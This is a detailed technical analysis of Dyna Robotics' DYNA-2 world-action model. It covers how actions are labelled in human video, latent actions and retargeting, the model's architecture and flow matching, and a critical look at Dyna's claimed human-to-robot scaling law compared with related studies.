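Some developers train on video without any action labels. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a first stage that uses human, robot and simulated footage and leaves actions until later. *Ego4WAM* found that video-only pretraining on all 15,000 hours improved its robot results, to 14.13% and 9.45% on its two measures. A further stage with labels for 12,000 of those hours raised them to 15.04% and 10.78%. This modest gain can't be attributed to the labels alone, since the later stage also included robot data.

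At least a quarter of Dyna's million hours had action labels. In one experiment, Dyna kept the labelled video fixed at 250,000 hours and added up to 750,000 hours used only for video prediction. It is unclear whether those 750,000 hours had no labels or Dyna left the labels out for the test. Either way, DYNA-2 probably learned from at least ten times as much action data as *EgoScale* had. The main benefit for Dyna was that software could produce this data from video, without needing a robot and an operator.

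### Latent actions

*DreamDojo* uses latent actions instead of hand tracking for its 44,000 hours of video. These are short codes that a model learns in order to describe what changed between one frame and the next. According to the paper, trackers struggle when objects hide the hands or the camera moves, and hand poses miss what the rest of the body does, such as walking.

The first half of the latent action model compresses the difference between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers. The second half must reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers. In the bottle example, the earlier frame already shows the kitchen, the bottle and the hand, so the numbers are best used to describe how the hand moved. No one has to label the hand. Training also penalizes the first half for putting extra information into the numbers.

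To test this method, the developers compared it with labels from special equipment. One set of labels came from sensor gloves and trackers in the laboratory, and the other came from hand poses that Apple's Vision Pro headset recorded for a public dataset called EgoDex. The developers pretrained versions of the model on human video in different ways, adapted each one to the same humanoid robot, and tested how well it predicted video of the robot handling unfamiliar objects. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, which measure how closely the predicted frames match the real ones, so higher is better.

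| Pretraining on human video | Laboratory test | EgoDex test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video without actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Movements measured by equipment | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Latent actions achieved 88% of the improvement that measured movements brought in the laboratory test, and 75% in the EgoDex test. Video without actions was much less reliable, and on EgoDex it didn't help. But the differences are all small, since even measured movements reduced the squared pixel error by only about 8% and 11% in the two tests.

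The experiment doesn't show whether latent actions are better than Dyna's labels. *DreamDojo* notes that gloves and a Vision Pro measure hands more accurately than software can from ordinary video, so Dyna's labels might have scored lower than the bottom row. The *DreamDojo* model also differs from a policy, because it takes a robot's action and predicts what the camera will see, while a policy has to choose the action.

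The main weakness of latent actions is that their 32 numbers have no units and no robot can carry them out directly, whereas a label of 2 cm and 15 degrees can be interpreted for any robot arm. This weakness is more serious for a policy. For each new robot, *DreamDojo*'s developers replace the layer that reads actions and retrain the model on that robot's recordings. Latent actions may also capture the camera's movement instead of the hands' movement, because nearly every pixel in a first-person video changes when the person turns their head. Le Fil Robotique's *RynnVLA-Latent* (2026) describes a newer method that separates the camera's movement from the latent action. JD's JoyAI-RA 0.5 combines latent actions with a shared format for human and robot movements, so it can use video with or without labels.

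### Retargeting the hand to a robot

Retargeting goes further than Dyna's labels by converting a person's hand movement into joint movements for a particular robot. The simplest method is to search for joint angles that put the robot's hand where the person's was. This often fails because no such angles exist, according to *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap* (2025). The robot's fingers may be too short, or a joint may not bend far enough.

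*EgoScale* used retargeting for the fingers only. It described the wrist with relative movements, much as Dyna did, but converted the 21 points of each human hand into angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. The conversion keeps the finger movements that Dyna's grasp signal discards, but it ties the labels to one hand design. NVIDIA nonetheless reported that the resulting policy transferred well to hands with fewer joints.

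A robot can copy every joint angle of a human hand and still drop a bottle, because matching the hand's shape doesn't ensure the right forces between the fingers and the object. Paliwal and colleagues address this with a physics simulator. Their software first reconstructs the hand and the object in 3D and tracks both through the clip. It then simulates many variations of the robot's movement and favours those in which the object moves as it did in the video. At the start, the simulator holds the object still while the robot hand finds a good grip. Random pushes during the simulation eliminate grips that only just work.

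This succeeded on 71% of 655 movements reconstructed from everyday video, compared with 25% for an earlier method. Most of the improvement came from letting the hand find its grip first. On cleaner recordings from motion-capture equipment, the new method succeeded 81% of the time and the earlier one 72%, so the new method helps most when the tracking is poor. A movement counted as a success if the object was off by no more than 10 cm and about 29 degrees on average, which is a fairly loose standard. The team also checked 500 of the movements by eye and ran ten on real robot hands, including whisking, pouring and hammering.

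When it works, retargeting produces finished robot data with a physically plausible grip, which neither Dyna's labels nor latent actions provide. But it has to be redone for each robot hand, and it takes minutes of computing per clip. A million hours of video contains 360 million ten-second clips, so even one minute per clip would add up to six million hours of computing. The method also assumes rigid objects, so it can't handle the towels and clothes that Dyna's robots fold. It can't always distinguish a finger touching an object from one just in front of it. And because it tracks a single object without modeling how parts connect, it isn't made for a cap that has to turn on its bottle.

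Developers can also combine hand tracking with a model trained on robots. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) replaces the person in a video with a robot and uses a model trained on teleoperation data to estimate the robot's actions from the altered video. That model located the wrist less accurately than ordinary hand tracking, so the researchers kept its finger joint estimates and used the hand tracker to correct the wrist. This result is mildly encouraging for Dyna, whose labels depend on the wrist and use very little finger data.

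## How the model predicts video and actions

Dyna built DYNA-2 as a mixture of transformers, in which video and actions have separate networks that exchange information. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, works on tokens, which are small pieces of input turned into lists of numbers. In each layer, attention updates each token using information from others. Developers can block attention between particular tokens, and Dyna's choice of what to block determines how DYNA-2 controls a robot.

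### Separate streams for video and actions

To make video tokens, software compresses the frames and cuts the result into patches. The action tokens represent the movements in an action chunk. There are usually far more video tokens than action tokens. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an open research model from Stanford University, uses two camera images, each only 128 pixels square. A chunk of 16 movements still comes with 128 video tokens, and sharper images would need many more. Because there are so many video tokens, generating video takes most of the computing in a world-action model.

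Separate networks let a developer keep the action network small. OpenWAM has five billion parameters (learned numbers) for video and two billion for actions. Dyna gave its action network fewer layers than its video network and connected the two early on. Dyna reported that this made the robot respond faster without making it worse at its tasks. In its announcement, Dyna did not give DYNA-2's size or name the video model it started from.

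When a robot running DYNA-2 has to open a bottle, the written instruction goes to the video network, and the robot's joint readings go straight to the action network. Video tokens can use information only from their own moment and earlier ones, which suits a robot because it never has later frames to work with.

Action tokens can use every other action token in the chunk, including later ones, because the model produces the whole chunk together. This helps when turning a bottle cap, since the best angle for gripping it depends on how far the wrist must then turn. Action tokens can also use past and present video, but Dyna blocked them from using future video.

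In training, the future video is the rest of the recording. If the action tokens could use it, the network could work out the wrist's movement from frames that already show it. It would then do badly on a robot, where those frames don't exist yet. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) describes the same kind of block in another model as a way to keep future information from leaking into the actions.

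The instruction reaches the action tokens only through the video tokens, which combine it with the picture. This may stop the action network from learning to connect words with movements while ignoring what is on the table. But the video tokens could fail to pass on part of the instruction. Dyna Robotics reported that training on video prediction improved scores by 133% on tasks where robots had to make different motions on command, so the indirect route evidently works to some extent. OpenWAM, by contrast, sends the instruction to both networks.

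### Flow matching

Both networks learn through flow matching, a method for turning random noise into realistic video or movements in a series of steps. For each number in a training example, such as one part of a wrist movement, the software draws a random number $e$ and mixes it with the true value $x$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,e + t\,x$$

The mixture is all noise when $t$ is 0 and the true value when $t$ is 1. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the context, such as the current camera images, and must predict $x - e$, the change from the noise to the true value.

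If $x$ is 0.8, $e$ is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. The correct prediction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Multiplying that prediction by the remaining 0.75 and adding it to the mixture gives the true value, −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8.

The network usually can't predict perfectly, because many combinations of noise and true value produce the same mixture. Its best prediction is their average. This would be a problem if the model had to produce a movement in one step. Suppose a glass stands in front of the bottle, and people reach around it on the right (0.8) as often as on the left (−0.8). The average is 0, which would send the hand into the glass.

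Flow matching avoids this problem by taking small steps and making a new prediction after each one. If the noise starts at 0.3, the first prediction points towards 0, but the value moves only slightly in that direction. As $t$ grows, a positive value becomes stronger evidence for the path on the right, and later predictions take it to 0.8. Noise that starts below zero ends up at −0.8. The hand goes around the glass in both cases, but the network has to run several times to produce one movement.

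### The video loss and the action loss

A loss measures how wrong a network's predictions are, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. DYNA-2 has one loss for video and one for actions. Let $z$ be the compressed future video, $a$ the action chunk, $c$ the past and present video together with the instruction, and $q$ the joint readings. The two losses are then

$$L_{\text{video}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(z_t, t, c) - (z - e_z)\rVert^2$$

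$$L_{\text{action}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(a_t, t, c, q) - (a - e_a)\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the video prediction, $u$ is the action prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training clips, noise and values of $t$. The noisy future video $z_t$ appears in the first formula but not in the second, which reflects Dyna's block.

Both losses train the part of the network that processes $c$. The action network predicts a wrist movement using the video network's tokens for the current scene, so reducing the action loss also changes many of the video network parameters that the video loss changes. Whether the fingers are already touching the cap, for example, affects both the next frames and the next movement, so both losses train the network to represent it. Developers can leave out the action loss for clips without usable movement labels.

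Training on both losses together can also do harm. Chen (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, found that adding action components to a video model without enough care can badly weaken its ability to handle new situations. One remedy is to train the video network first, then freeze it and train only the action network. Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, compared this with joint training in a policy that, like DYNA-2, acts without using predicted video. In simulated tasks with altered objects, starting positions, instructions and goals, the policy succeeded in 51.3% of attempts with the frozen video network and 44.5% when the two networks had trained together. But freezing gave worse results on a larger and more varied dataset.

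### Whether DYNA-2 imagines before it acts

DYNA-2 controls a robot by using flow matching to turn a chunk of random numbers into movements. It doesn't generate future video to do this.

DYNA-2 can generate video of what might happen next, and was trained to do so throughout, but the robot's movements don't depend on generated video. The robot benefits from a video network that has learned which details of a scene matter for what comes next. Jason Ma's statement in the announcement that the model "imagines how the physical world moves before taking action" is therefore a misleading description of how DYNA-2 controls a robot.

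Skipping video generation saves time, which matters because the world changes while the model is working. If the bottle slips, the next camera image shows it and the next action chunk can correct for it. A model that took several seconds to generate a video would still be using the old image.

*Fast-WAM* (2026) tested the same idea five months before Dyna's announcement. Its model also trained on video prediction and skipped it when controlling a robot. It did about as well as versions that generated future video before acting, whereas removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. *Fast-WAM* concluded that predicting video may be useful mainly for what the model learns from it during training. If so, Dyna lost little by skipping video generation when its model controls a robot.

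### Predicting the video first

The main alternative is to generate a video of the task and then work out which movements would produce it. The second step is called inverse dynamics, which NVIDIA's survey defines as inferring the most plausible action from a current observation and a future one. *mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach et al., 2025) uses separate models for the two steps. The video model has already learned much about how objects move, so the robot recordings are needed mainly for learning control.

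Developers may also be able to reuse the action model across tasks. Working out how a wrist moved between two images is much the same problem whether the robot is stacking bowls or putting away a book. Yu and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, pairing a video predictor adapted to each task with an action model that had never been trained on that task. The robot succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 10.5% for a policy with no adaptation and 93% for a fully adapted one.

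The action model reached 84% after training on a wide range of movements, including many that didn't complete any task, but only 21.5% after training on successful demonstrations alone. The adapted video predictors also came from models that had already been trained on actions from the new tasks, so the test doesn't show that a robot could learn a task from video alone.

Generating the video in this approach takes time, and errors in the video can lead to wrong movements. If the video shows the gripper closing beside the cap, a good inverse dynamics model will make the robot do the same.

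### Predicting both together

Ye and colleagues took another approach with DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that generates video and actions together to avoid mismatches between them. They found that DreamZero's movements closely followed its video, even on unfamiliar tasks, and that larger video models produced better video and movements.

DreamZero generates video in short pieces. After the robot carries out an action chunk, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so mistakes in the video don't build up. Without optimization, the model would take more than five seconds to produce each action chunk. Changes such as running parts of it in parallel, storing intermediate results and using less precise numbers made it 38 times faster, so it can produce about seven chunks a second.

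Because DreamZero's movements match its predicted video, a developer can watch the video to get a fair idea of what the robot will do. This wouldn't work reliably with DYNA-2. Its video might show the robot reaching around the left of the glass while its action chunk goes around the right, and both could be good ways to reach the bottle.

### What OpenWAM's comparison found

DreamZero, *mimic-video* and DYNA-2 are hard to compare because they differ in size, training data and much else. To avoid this problem, Yu and colleagues built four versions of OpenWAM that differ only in what order they generate video and actions and which future tokens can use each other. The decoupled version, in which neither the future video nor the actions can use the other, is the closest of the four to how DYNA-2 controls a robot.

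The researchers tested the versions on LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It has four sets of ten tasks, and one set contains longer tasks with several steps. The researchers trained each version three times and gave each trained copy 500 attempts at every set.

| Version of OpenWAM | Average success, all four sets | Success on the longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Video first, then actions | 98.6% | 97.8% |
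| Decoupled | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Video and actions together | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Actions first, then video | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Predicting the video first worked best, but the decoupled version was only 0.6 points behind. Skipping the stage in which the video model trained on more than 10,000 hours of mostly robot footage had a far larger effect. Without that stage, the video-first version's success on the longer tasks fell from 97.8% to 68.4%. The stage also taught the model to generate video in order, one chunk after another, so the extra footage may not account for the whole difference.

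These results support Dyna's choice, but LIBERO is too easy to distinguish good policies. All four versions were trained on the tasks they were tested on, and nearly every attempt succeeded, so a predicted video could help only a little. On real robots, Yu and colleagues tested only two versions, with tasks such as toasting bread and finishing a small Rubik's cube. The version that predicted video first succeeded 92.1% of the time, and the version that predicted video and actions together succeeded 91.9% of the time. They didn't report a real-robot result for the decoupled version.

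### Evidence that imagining the future helps

Kapoor and colleagues found a much larger difference when they tested in environments that were not in the training data. They compared a policy based on *Fast-WAM*, which acts without generating future video, with one that generates the video first. Both used the same five-billion-parameter video model and learned to act from DROID, a collection of about 95,000 recordings of a robot arm in 564 scenes.

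In simulation, the policy that generated future video succeeded in 96.7% of attempts, and the policy that skipped it succeeded in 9.2%. On a real robot, the rates were 80% and 13.3%. One real-robot task was to put three blocks in a bowl. The policy that skipped future video got at least one block into the bowl in 80% of attempts, but never all three. In other attempts, it handled objects unrelated to the instruction or gave up on an object after failing to grasp it.

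This result seriously challenges the view that video prediction is useful only in training. DYNA-2 skips future video in the same way, and Dyna wants its robots to work at sites they have never seen. But skipping the video doesn't seem enough to explain such a low score, because Kapoor and colleagues also tested π0.5, a well-known VLA that doesn't generate video at all, and it succeeded in 65% of the simulated attempts. A policy can evidently cope with these places without predicting video, perhaps if it has learned from enough varied action data.

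DYNA-2 had far more training data than the policy that failed, including at least 250,000 hours of labelled human video. It also did much better than its predecessor on a familiar job at an unseen customer site. A good way to test whether predicted video helps in unfamiliar kitchens would be to train two copies of DYNA-2 identically, let only one use predicted video, and compare them there.

Kapoor and colleagues also found a way to get most of the benefit with less computation. Their model, iWAM, runs the video network once and passes its intermediate results to the action network, without finishing the video. A single run of an ordinary flow-matching model isn't very useful, because in the example of the hand and the glass it would point to the average of the two paths. The researchers therefore trained the video network to make large jumps between noise and finished video in either direction.

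During training, iWAM turns the real future video into the noise that would have produced it. It then runs the network once from that noise, and the action network learns from the intermediate results. If the person in the recording reached around the right side of the glass, the noise leads to the same path, so the video and the movement agree. When iWAM controls a robot, it starts from random noise instead, which picks one plausible future. It succeeded in 93.3% of attempts in simulation, and a version with fewer action steps reached 85% on the real robot. It was also about six times faster than generating the video first.

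### Generating video in a tenth of a second

Separately from its work on robot control, Dyna also sped up DYNA-2's video generation. The original model took 10,203 milliseconds on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to generate three seconds of video from three camera views. It ran its network 100 times to turn noise into a finished video. Dyna used distillation, which trains a second model to reproduce the first one's results with less computing. The new model runs its network once and takes 110 milliseconds.

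That is about 93 times faster. Nearly all the gain comes from using fewer runs, since each run of the original took about 102 milliseconds. The original needed more than three seconds of computing for each second of video, while the new one generates video about 27 times faster than it plays.

The faster model's main loss is in movement. Its videos contain 75% as much motion as real recordings, and less than the original model's videos. This is a typical risk of generating video in one step, because averaging several possible movements tends to produce a smaller one. In a video of a bottle, the hand might stop short of the cap or not turn it far enough.

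Dyna also measured flicker, or unwanted changes in brightness and detail from frame to frame. The faster model scored 1.94, compared with 2.37 for real footage, so its video is a little steadier. The lack of motion may be part of the reason. The model scored 121 on Fréchet video distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real clips. Lower is better, but scores from different sets of clips aren't comparable, so this one is little use for comparing the model with other companies' video generators.

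Fast video generation could make it practical for a robot to predict the future before acting. At 110 milliseconds, generating the video would take less time than DreamZero needs for one action chunk. Chen's model already works roughly this way, using a video generator distilled to a single step as a visual planner for the action network. It beat the best competing model by 18.5 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks with a real two-armed robot. If Dyna did the same, the missing motion would matter more, because a hand that stops short in the video might also stop short on the robot.

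*DreamDojo* suggests other uses for fast video generation. Developers can test a policy in generated video before trying it on a robot, which saves time and avoids breaking objects. A robot can compare the likely results of several movements and choose the best, and an operator can practise steering a simulated robot. *DreamDojo*'s model generates nearly 11 frames a second.

All of these uses need a model that can predict the result of a given movement, including a bad one. It is unclear whether Dyna's faster model can take a movement as input. Even if it can, video of people doing their jobs well may not teach it enough about failure. Yu and colleagues gave a video model a robot's starting position and a sequence of movements, then checked which of 16 real outcomes its prediction most resembled. After training on successful demonstrations alone, the model matched the right outcome 21.1%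 of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Training on a wide range of other movements, many of them useless for the task, raised this to 71.3%. For this purpose, footage of people fumbling with bottle caps could help Dyna's model more than another thousand hours of people opening them.

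## How results changed from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours

To measure the effect of more video, Dyna trained models on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours and gave them all the same tests. From the smallest training set to the largest, the error in predicting people's movements fell by about an eighth. The error in predicting the movements of robots that weren't in the training data fell by about a third, mostly between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

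### The data ladder

Each training set contains all of the smaller ones, so the 10,000-hour set is the 1,000-hour set plus 9,000 new hours. Dyna kept the mix of sources the same in all four sets, according to a summary of its technical report that gmagazine republished from the news site MarkTechPost. Researchers call this a data ladder, and each training set is a rung.

Keeping the mix of activities fixed across the sets prevents a change in content from being mistaken for the effect of more hours. If the smallest set were mostly sewing and the largest mostly kitchen work, the largest might produce a better kitchen robot because a larger share of its video was relevant. The sets are also nested, so a larger set includes every useful clip in a smaller one.

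Dyna scored every model on the same 100 hours of human video, which it had kept out of training, so no model could do well by memorising the test clips. But the clips could still show people and homes that appear elsewhere in the training video. A regular collector may record 90 hours a month in a few places. The million-hour set would include nearly all the rest of that person's footage, while the 1,000-hour set might include a few minutes of it. Unless Dyna excluded all footage of the people or homes in the test clips from training, part of the improvement on human video, though not on the robot test, may come from training on more footage of the same homes.

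gmagazine gives no model size, number of training steps or amount of computing for any of the four models, so it is unclear whether they were the same size and had the same amount of training. This matters because neither of the usual ways to train such models completely isolates the effect of data. *Ropedia W0* (2026), a model that predicts video of robots moving around and handling things, was trained in one pass through its human video and tested along the way. Every hour was new to the model, but by the time it had seen ten times as much video, it had also trained ten times as long.

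The alternative is to train every model for the same number of steps. A model with 1,000 hours of video then repeats each clip a thousand times as often as a model with a million hours, and may start to memorise. *EgoScale* found that models with 1,000 or 2,000 hours improved at first and then stalled or got worse on new video. NVIDIA's researchers compared each model at its best point, which limits the effect of memorisation. If Dyna compared its models at the end of training instead, memorisation could have made the models with less video look worse and the benefit of more data look larger.

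Model size could distort the results for the largest datasets. A model that is too small may stop learning from additional data, which researchers call ossification. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes this in robot models with around a billion parameters, whereas researchers had seen it in language models only at around ten million. A larger model might have gained more from the last 900,000 hours if Dyna used one fairly small model throughout. If it instead used bigger models for the larger datasets, some of the improvement came from their size.

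### What the scores measure

The main score is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between predicted and recorded movements. On human video, Dyna compared predictions with its pseudo-action labels for the wrist and grip. For the robot test, it used recordings of 39 tasks on two stationary, two-armed robot platforms. Twelve were Dyna's own tasks, and 27 came from the public xdof ABC dataset.

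No robot moves during this test, so each new camera image shows the result of the recorded movements, whatever the model predicted. If the model's first predicted movement would have knocked over a bottle, the next image still shows the bottle standing. On a working robot, one such mistake can make all the later steps fail.

MSE can also give a better score to a worse movement. In the earlier example of a glass in front of a bottle, people reach around the glass on the right (0.8) as often as on the left (−0.8). A model that picks a side at random is exactly right half the time and misses by 1.6 the other half, so its MSE is half of 1.6², or 1.28. A model that always predicts 0 would push the hand into the glass, but its MSE is lower, at 0.64.

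Dyna's accuracy scores are less vulnerable to this. Accuracy@0.5 is presumably the share of predictions within 0.5 of the recorded movement, and accuracy@0.1 the share within 0.1. The model that picks a side would score 50% on both, and the one that always predicts 0 would score 0%.

| Hours of human video | Human MSE | Human accuracy@0.1 | Human accuracy@0.5 | Robot MSE | Robot accuracy@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
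| 1,000 | 0.062 | 1.7% | 40% | 0.180 | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 2.1% | 44% | 0.174 | 7.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 2.4% | 45% | 0.124 | 13.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 2.6% | 47% | 0.117 | 15.9% |

The accuracy scores look strangely low given how small the errors are. A miss of more than 0.5 has a squared error of more than 0.25, so if a quarter of the predicted numbers missed by that much, they alone would push the MSE above 0.062. Even the 1,000-hour model must therefore have had at least three quarters of its numbers within 0.5, yet its accuracy@0.5 on human video was only 40%. Assuming both scores use the same units, accuracy must be stricter than the share of numbers within 0.5. It probably counts a movement as correct only if all its numbers are close at once.

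Accuracy@0.1 on human video rose by 51% between 1,000 and 1,000,000 hours, while MSE improved by only 12%. gmagazine concludes that more data helps precision most, but the rise in accuracy may reflect a small improvement in many numbers at once. If a movement has 14 numbers, seven for each hand, and their errors are independent, each number must be within 0.1 about 75% of the time for all 14 to be within 0.1 in 1.7% of cases. Raising that 75% to 77% would lift the combined score to 2.6%. Even with a million hours, fewer than 3% of the movements met the standard.

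### The fitted laws

Dyna fitted a power law to each score. With $D$ as the hours of human video, the laws for the two errors are

$$\text{human MSE} = 0.0691\,D^{-0.0184}$$

$$\text{robot MSE} = 0.306\,D^{-0.0713}$$

In a power law, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor. For the robot error, that factor is $10^{-0.0713}$, or about 0.85, which is a reduction of about 15%. For the human error, it is about 0.96, a reduction of about 4%.

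Both errors fall slowly as the amount of data grows. Halving the robot error would take about 17,000 times as much data, which from a starting point of a million hours means 17 billion hours, or about two hours of video from every person on Earth. Halving the human error would take more than 20 million billion times as much data, so adding data can't achieve it in practice.

A likely reason is that some of the human error can't be removed. Nobody can tell from a picture whether a person will reach left or right around a glass, and the labels contain mistakes. Scaling laws for language models often include a constant for this kind of error. Dyna's formulas don't, so they imply that enough data would bring the error to zero. But with only four points, Dyna could hardly have estimated such a constant reliably.

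At ten million hours, the company's next target, the robot law gives an error of about 0.097. That forecast is fairly uncertain, and if the next tenfold increase cut the error by the same percentage as the last one, the error would be about 0.110. Dyna has already reached 0.084, lower than either number, in an experiment that combined 250,000 hours of labelled video with 750,000 hours used only for video prediction. That experiment may have differed from the ladder in other ways too, but it suggests that changing how the model uses a million hours can help as much as collecting nine million more.

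### How smooth the improvement is

Dyna Robotics announced that its robots get better "smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human data" and that it had seen no plateau. Four data points are too few to show the effect of every added hour, and the points for robot error don't lie close to a smooth curve.

| Hours of human video | Measured robot MSE | Robot MSE from the law | Measured cut from the previous rung |
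|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.180 | 0.187 | – |
| 10,000 | 0.174 | 0.159 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.124 | 0.135 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 6% |

The law implies a 15% cut for each tenfold increase in data, but none of the measured cuts is close to that. About four fifths of the total fall came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. The increases from 1,000 to 10,000 hours and from 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours made rather little difference.

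The reported fit looks better than this because R², the usual measure of fit, can easily be high with only four points. An R² of 1 means the points lie exactly on the line, and Dyna's robot law scored 0.884. If the error stayed flat from 1,000 to 10,000 hours, dropped once, and then stayed flat from 100,000 to a million, a straight line fitted to those four points would still have an R² of 0.80. Dyna's 0.884 is therefore weak evidence for a steady trend.

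A harder test of "predictably" is to fit the law to the three smaller datasets and use it to predict the result at a million hours. The fit predicts a robot error of 0.108, and the measured error was 0.117. The prediction was only about 8% too low, but the last 900,000 hours brought less than half of the expected improvement. That shortfall would matter more to a company deciding whether to pay for those hours.

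The human error is steadier but changes little. It fell from 0.057 to 0.056 between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, and because these numbers are rounded, the true drop could be anywhere from near zero to nearly 0.002.

Part of Dyna's claim holds up. Every score in the table improved at every step, and robot accuracy@0.5 more than doubled from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours. In the introduction to its interview with Jason Ma, TMTPost described the finding more carefully than Dyna did in its announcement, saying that with more human video, the model got better at predicting robot movements that were not in its pretraining. The results support this narrower claim without any formula.

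### The jump between 10,000 and 100,000 hours

Dyna reported an inflection in the robot results between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, but its cause is unclear. The human scores do little to explain it. Human error fell by 8% from 1,000 to 10,000 hours, when robot error barely changed, and by only 2% from 10,000 to 100,000 hours, when robot error fell by 29%. What the model learned in the second step was therefore of little use for predicting people's movements.

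Transfer to robots may require a minimum amount of human video. *UniWAM* (2026) found such a threshold by comparing models trained on robot recordings alone with models also trained on an equal number of hours of human video. With small amounts of data, adding human video made robots worse at handling unfamiliar conditions. It began to help once the training data reached 1,000 hours, and it helped more as the data grew. That threshold is at most a tenth of Dyna's. Perhaps the robot recordings, which DYNA-2 lacked, made it easier for the model to connect hands with grippers.

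Variety could also explain the jump. *Ego4WAM* concluded that more human video doesn't always improve performance, and that total hours are an inadequate measure of useful scale because task diversity matters separately. A random tenth of Dyna's video would contain fewer people and workplaces than the whole, even with the same mix of sources. The 100,000-hour set may have been the first with enough footage of some rare situation that resembles a robot at a table, such as work filmed from an unusual height.

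Chance may also explain part of the jump. Two training runs on the same data give slightly different models, and a single 10,000-hour sample could be unusually poor. Average scores on physical robots after post-training also rose most at this step, but they came from the same four pretrained models, so one unusually good or bad model would affect both results.

Dyna could test these explanations without collecting more video. Models trained on 20,000 and 50,000 hours would show whether the error drops suddenly or falls steadily across the gap. Three more models, each trained on a different 10,000 hours, would show how much the result depends on the sample. If their errors ranged from 0.165 to 0.180, the changes at either end of the range of dataset sizes would be too small to interpret, but 0.124 would still be well below the sample variation. The five extra models would use 100,000 hours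 in total, so if training compute grows in proportion to the amount of video, they would need about a tenth as much as the million-hour model.

Scores for individual tasks would also help. A similar drop on all 39 would suggest that the model had learned something general about robots, but the same average could come from large improvements on a few tasks and almost none on the rest.

### What EgoScale had already shown

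NVIDIA's researchers had tested a smaller range in February 2026, training models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. The full *EgoScale* collection covers 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks, mostly filmed in ordinary homes, shops and workplaces. To measure the models' error in predicting human movement, the researchers took 2,000 recordings the models hadn't seen and picked 20 moments from each. The model made 16 predictions at each moment, and the researchers compared their average with the person's actual movement. Averaging favours the middle path in cases like the glass and the bottle, so movements that would fail may score well on this measure too.

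The results fitted a formula almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9983:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

The paper defines $D$ as hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula works if $D$ is in thousands of hours. It then gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and about 0.015 at 20,000.

The *EgoScale* formula is a log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in data subtracts the same amount from the error. A power law like Dyna's removes the same percentage each time. The two give similar results over a short range but diverge over a long one. The *EgoScale* formula reaches zero error at around three million hours, so it must stop being accurate before then, and the researchers didn't extrapolate beyond the range they measured. Dyna's error on human data fell much more slowly, by 12% over a thousandfold increase in data,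 compared with 37% over a twentyfold increase in the *EgoScale* formula. Part of the gap may come from different tests, since *EgoScale* also scored finger movements. The gap may also mean that the fast early gains don't last.

*EgoScale* then tested the models on a real robot with two five-fingered hands. After post-training, the robot had to roll up a shirt, separate a single card from a deck, move fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps and transfer liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose with each increase in human video, from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000. Models with lower error on human data also did better on the robot.

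That relation is useful because testing on video is much cheaper than testing on robots. Dyna's results suggest that it may not always hold, since the error on human video changed little when the error on robots dropped by 29%. But the two studies measured different things. NVIDIA's robot had already learned from recordings of each task, and the human labels described the robot's own type of hand, while Dyna tested predictions for robots that its models had never encountered.

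### JD's two experiments

JD published *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) in the same month as Dyna's announcement. It reports two series of training runs on increasing amounts of data, both scored on a physical two-armed AgiBot robot. In the shorter series, JD pretrained models on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a 20,000-hour collection of human video, then gave each the same post-training on robot recordings. The average score on eight pick-and-place tasks rose from 47.8 to 85.6 out of 100. Under unfamiliar conditions, such as new objects, positions or lighting, it rose from 37.6 to 60.2. Here too, the model trained on the least video memorised its training data, and its error on new human video fell and then rose during training.

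In the longer series of tests, JD used up to 53,000 hours of human video to train the part of its model that predicts what will happen next, and kept the robot data the same. Going from about 10% to 25% of the human video raised the score under unfamiliar conditions from 56.9 to 67.7. Going from 25% to 100% raised it only to 72.4, despite the larger relative increase in data. On familiar tasks, the model trained on the full collection scored 97.5, which leaves little room to improve.

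JD's scores kept rising, but the gains under unfamiliar conditions were clearly slowing. JD's paper nonetheless describes the results as showing no sign of a plateau. JD didn't fit a formula, so it made no forecast that later results could contradict. JD's evidence is more direct than Dyna's prediction test in one respect, because a robot had to carry out the movements.

### Whether Dyna was first

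Dyna's claim to the first human-to-robot scaling law depends on what that phrase means. Scaling laws for robots predate this work. *EgoScale* cites earlier research, based on data collected for robots, in which a robot policy's ability to handle new settings grew roughly as a power law with the number of training environments and objects, while extra demonstrations soon stopped helping.

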